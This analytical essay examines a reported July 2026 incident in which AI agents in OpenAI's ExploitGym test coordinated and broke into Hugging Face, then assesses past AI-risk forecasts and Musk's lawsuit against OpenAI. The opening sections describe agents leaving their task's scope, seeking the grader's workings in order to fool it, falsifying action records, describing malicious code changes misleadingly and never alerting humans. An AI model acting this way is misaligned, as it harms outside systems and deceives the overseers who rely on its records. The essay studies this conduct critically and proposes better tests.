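The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of the first messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this grader so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI program sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified the main motive as finding information about the grader for about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these results closely. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the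 ones they already had.

Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the agents may not have seen their work as cheating. Evidence published in August contradicts this, because many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

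Omohundro's argument predicted much of this. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed an interest in passwords or shared computing resources, which would be useful for almost any task. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever access might help the group. But the agents did not put their own survival first. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents. One wrote that its own chances were probably near zero already and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This is consistent with Omohundro's argument, in which the machine valued survival only as a means, but not with the popular picture of a machine that will do anything to stay switched on.

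Sceptics can reply that OpenAI had created almost ideal conditions for trouble. It had asked the models to hack, given them tasks with no solution and left safeguards off. It had also accidentally rewarded similar cheating during training. The July attack looks like a large and alarming case of what Sam Altman had noticed in programs as a student. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. OpenAI later found that, in the same test, the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT service can make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

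That is a large reduction, but the number of agents matters too. If one agent in 20 would attack an outside system under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, and a company running a million agents would still have 500 that would attack. These agents also shared what they found, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

The agents' narrow goal offers limited reassurance, because the hypothetical chess machine and paperclip maker described by Omohundro and Bostrom also had narrow goals. The July attack is a mild real example of a narrow goal leading to harm, but it doesn't support Barrat's further claim that an AI would become self-aware.

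The evidence on deception is also mixed. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small tests that were easy to spot. Their reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found few attempts to deceive people, although some agents described malicious changes to Hugging Face's code in bland and misleading terms. But investigators rely on the same records as a grader would, so an agent that learns to falsify them for a test score also learns to mislead investigators.

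People did stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control, but they were slow to notice that anything was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed how many chances OpenAI had missed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the ExploitGym test, where agents were already passing messages and probing the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

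Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including every agent the investigators identified as a main coordinator of the attack. The investigators do not know why. Other agents later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, and the company's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. The attack harmed no OpenAI customers' data, partly because of what the agents happened to be looking for.

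The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They could not run the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it. The text was also far too long for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Any resulting error would probably make the agents look less deceptive than they were.

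A repeat of the test could settle much of the dispute. Outside researchers would give the same model both possible and impossible tasks, and let half the agents report that a task is impossible without losing marks. If the attacks stopped in that half, the sceptics could fairly blame a badly designed test. If they continued, or if agents doing ordinary work with every safeguard on began breaking into other systems, that explanation would fail. The researchers would also have to try shutting agents down during a task, because the July incident gives very little evidence of whether they would resist. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so other developers could probably learn from the experiment as well as OpenAI.

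### Whether the forecasts were right

Most of the warners avoided dates. The table gives those who offered one, or at least said something specific enough to check.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy, 2000 | The breakthrough that makes molecular assemblers possible, quite likely within 20 years | 2020 | Wrong |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 | 2030 | Roughly right already, for specialised chips |
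| Bill Joy, 2000 | An intelligent robot is possible | 2030 | Open |
| James Barrat, 2013 | Computers as intelligent as people, in as little as ten years | 2023 at the earliest | Did not arrive at the earliest date |
| Elon Musk, November 2014 | A risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most | November 2024 | Too vague to score; too early on most readings |
| Bill Gates, January 2015 | Very good computer vision, speech and translation; robots that pick fruit or move patients | 2025 | Right about the software, too early about the robots |
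| Henry Kissinger, June 2018 | Driverless cars will probably be common on the roads | 2028 | Open, but unlikely |
| Eric Schmidt, May 2023 | AI will find unknown software flaws "reasonably soon" | None | Right by July 2026 |

Joy's forecast of hardware speed was more accurate than his account of how it would be achieved. A personal computer of 2000 could do a few billion calculations a second. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, can do a few thousand trillion, about a million times as many. The comparison favours the chip, because it reaches that speed only with less precise arithmetic and few people have one at home. Joy expected the gain to come from molecular electronics, but manufacturers achieved it with silicon.

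Michael Dertouzos had objected that faster chips would not make machines smarter. He was right that speed wasn't enough, since the gains also depended on better methods and enormous collections of text. But those methods would have been useless on the computers of 2000, so Joy was right to treat computing power as important. Joy's forecast of an intelligent robot by 2030 has a little over three years left. Software can now do many kinds of intellectual work, but no robot can yet look after a house as competently as an ordinary adult. Anyone judging the forecast in 2030 will first have to decide whether Joy meant intellectual ability alone or practical competence of this kind.

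Musk made his forecast in a comment that soon disappeared from the website Edge. If the attack on Hugging Face counts as something seriously dangerous, his forecast was off by about 20 months. If he meant a disaster that killed people because an AI had escaped control, he was wrong. He could also say he predicted only a risk, which may have existed without leading to anything. Because he could say that whatever happened, the forecast gives no reason to trust him as a forecaster.

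Kissinger's worry about how driverless cars would make moral choices assumed his forecast that they were coming soon. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had about 1,500 of them in May 2025, in a country with more than 280 million vehicles. Passengers in several cities use the cars every day, but making them common across the country by 2028 would require an extraordinary expansion.

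Most of the sceptics' forecasts cannot be judged yet, because Rodney Brooks, Andrew Ng and most of the researchers Etzioni polled were looking decades or centuries ahead. Later evidence counts most strongly against Brown and Duguid's dismissal of machine learning.

Expert forecasts have since moved earlier, but they still differ by decades depending on the question. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers a question they had first put to a smaller group in 2016. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and an even chance by 2047. A year earlier, the even-chance date had been 2060. When Grace and her colleagues asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the even-chance date was 2116, so the inconsistency between the two questions in the 2016 survey remained.

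Individuals disagree even more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, but might take much longer. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Both views could turn out to be right, since AI could become that capable soon and still take decades to change society.

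To settle a dispute about dates, forecasters have to state probabilities and agree in advance on what would count as the event happening. Joy's "possible by 2030" gives no probability, so it can't be scored. Stated probabilities can be scored with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. A forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 will score 0.01 if it fails to arrive and 0.81 if it does. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen a tenth of the time, but an average over many questions is informative.

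The July attack also weakens the sceptics' argument that superintelligence was far enough away to leave time for safeguards. Toby Walsh had expected the safeguards to be ready by the time machines matched people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not match people at everything, and they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They were still good enough at one dangerous skill to do what OpenAI had tried to prevent. The expected date of superintelligence is therefore a poor guide to when a company needs working safeguards.

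### How much weight outsiders' warnings deserve

Someone who can't judge the arguments about AI may still wonder whether to worry because Musk, Gates and Altman did. Probability theory offers a way to think about this, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a prominent person is three times as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. One warning triples the odds, and a second, independent warning triples them again, to 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance.

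If the second person is only repeating the first, the second warning would have come whether or not the danger was real, so it adds no evidence. The odds stay at 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. A second person who read the same book as the first, but might have noticed if its argument was bad, falls between these two cases. If that person's warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, they become 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33 per cent.

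The warners of 2014 and 2015 fall between the second and third cases. Musk, Gates and Altman all recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Barrat published before Bostrom, but both men drew on Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The four warnings therefore repeat much the same argument. Altman's warning deserves some extra weight because he could compare the book with his own experience in a laboratory.

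Other people who gave warnings were more independent, but they often warned about something other than a machine takeover. Joy wrote as much about germs as about robots, Kissinger wrote mainly about human judgement, and General Selva spoke about weapons. Any of these warnings could be right while the others were wrong. Kissinger's warning is therefore at most weak evidence that machines will take over, however eminent he was, and so is most of what Selva said.

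The factor of three is the least certain number in the example. A famous executive might warn about AI because the danger is real, but also because a book was persuasive or a journalist asked a question. If warnings are equally likely whether or not the danger exists, the factor is one and the reader's estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Reassurances also count as evidence, such as when Mark Zuckerberg told the public not to worry, as Schmidt did before he changed his mind. If such a statement is three times as likely when there is no danger, it cancels out one independent warning. Newspapers quote famous people who say something dramatic, so a reader who counts only the warnings will end up too worried.

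A better estimate would need a list of prominent outsiders' past warnings about new technology, compiled by someone who did not know which had come true. *Warnings*, a 2017 book by the former White House official Richard Clarke and the security consultant R. P. Eddy, examines people who foresaw disasters such as the flooding of New Orleans and were ignored. It also considers whether Yudkowsky might be another. But Clarke and Eddy chose their past cases because the warners had been right, so the book can't be used to estimate how often warners are wrong. Most of the warners in those cases were also experts with data, unlike Musk or Kissinger.

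Readers can check Omohundro's reasoning about the chess machine for themselves, so its strength doesn't depend on who repeats it. The outsiders' reputations mattered most in 2014, when few people had heard the argument, and matter much less now that anyone can compare it with what the agents did.

### Whether later conduct supports the charge of self-interest

Critics have accused Musk of warning about AI for his own benefit. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About two weeks before the letter appeared, he had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada, and a new company has an obvious interest in a pause by the companies ahead of it.

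Musk's decision to start xAI is weak evidence that his warnings were in bad faith. He could have believed that OpenAI needed a competitor, as OpenAI's founders had believed about Google, so he was roughly as likely to start the company if he was sincere as if he wasn't.

How Musk ran xAI is more revealing. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, and the company apologised. Any developer can make a mistake with a chatbot, but someone who had called AI a risk to civilisation might have been expected to take more care than most. On the other hand, his support for the stricter California bill in 2024 could have cost him money, since the bill would have covered large developers like xAI.

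Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made much more evidence public. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In February 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they "stole a charity" by adding a profit-making arm. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's non-profit parent and to remove both men. According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself pushed for a profit-making company, tried to gain control of it and left when he failed. They also pointed out that he sued only after he had a competing business. The evidence included texts in which Musk and Zuckerberg, who had quarrelled in public over the dangers of AI in 2017, discussed buying OpenAI together.

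Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* adds that, in the lawyers' account, Musk had known about the plans for a profit-making arm since at least 2017, the year of his speech to the governors, and had registered a company to serve as one. If the account is right, he was publicly asking for a regulator while privately trying to control one of the competitors. This would fit an ordinary wish for power or a sincere belief that AI was dangerous and that he was the right person to be in charge of it, though many people who wanted power have also held beliefs of that kind.

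On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the case was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk called it "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The jury decided only that Musk had missed a deadline, so its finding does not show whether he sued to sabotage a competitor or whether OpenAI's leaders broke their promises.

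The charge of self-interest is much weaker against Barrat than against Musk and Altman, because he has not built a company that would profit from the technology he warns about. In 2025 he published a second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, twelve years after the first. Frightening books do earn their authors money, and the market for this one was large by 2025, but he had started work on the subject around 2009, when most book buyers had never heard of it. His persistence is good evidence that he believes his warnings, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

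Steve Wozniak's views have changed more. He stopped worrying within three months of his 2015 warning, but in March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause. In October 2025 he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is close to the relinquishment Joy proposed, but it specifies the one thing researchers should give up, which Joy never did.

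Wozniak had no obvious way to profit from the ban, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his signature. But signing required little of him, and his earlier changes of mind are a reason to give his judgement little weight. For readers who want to rely on authority, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed deep learning, signed the same statement and are better people to start with.
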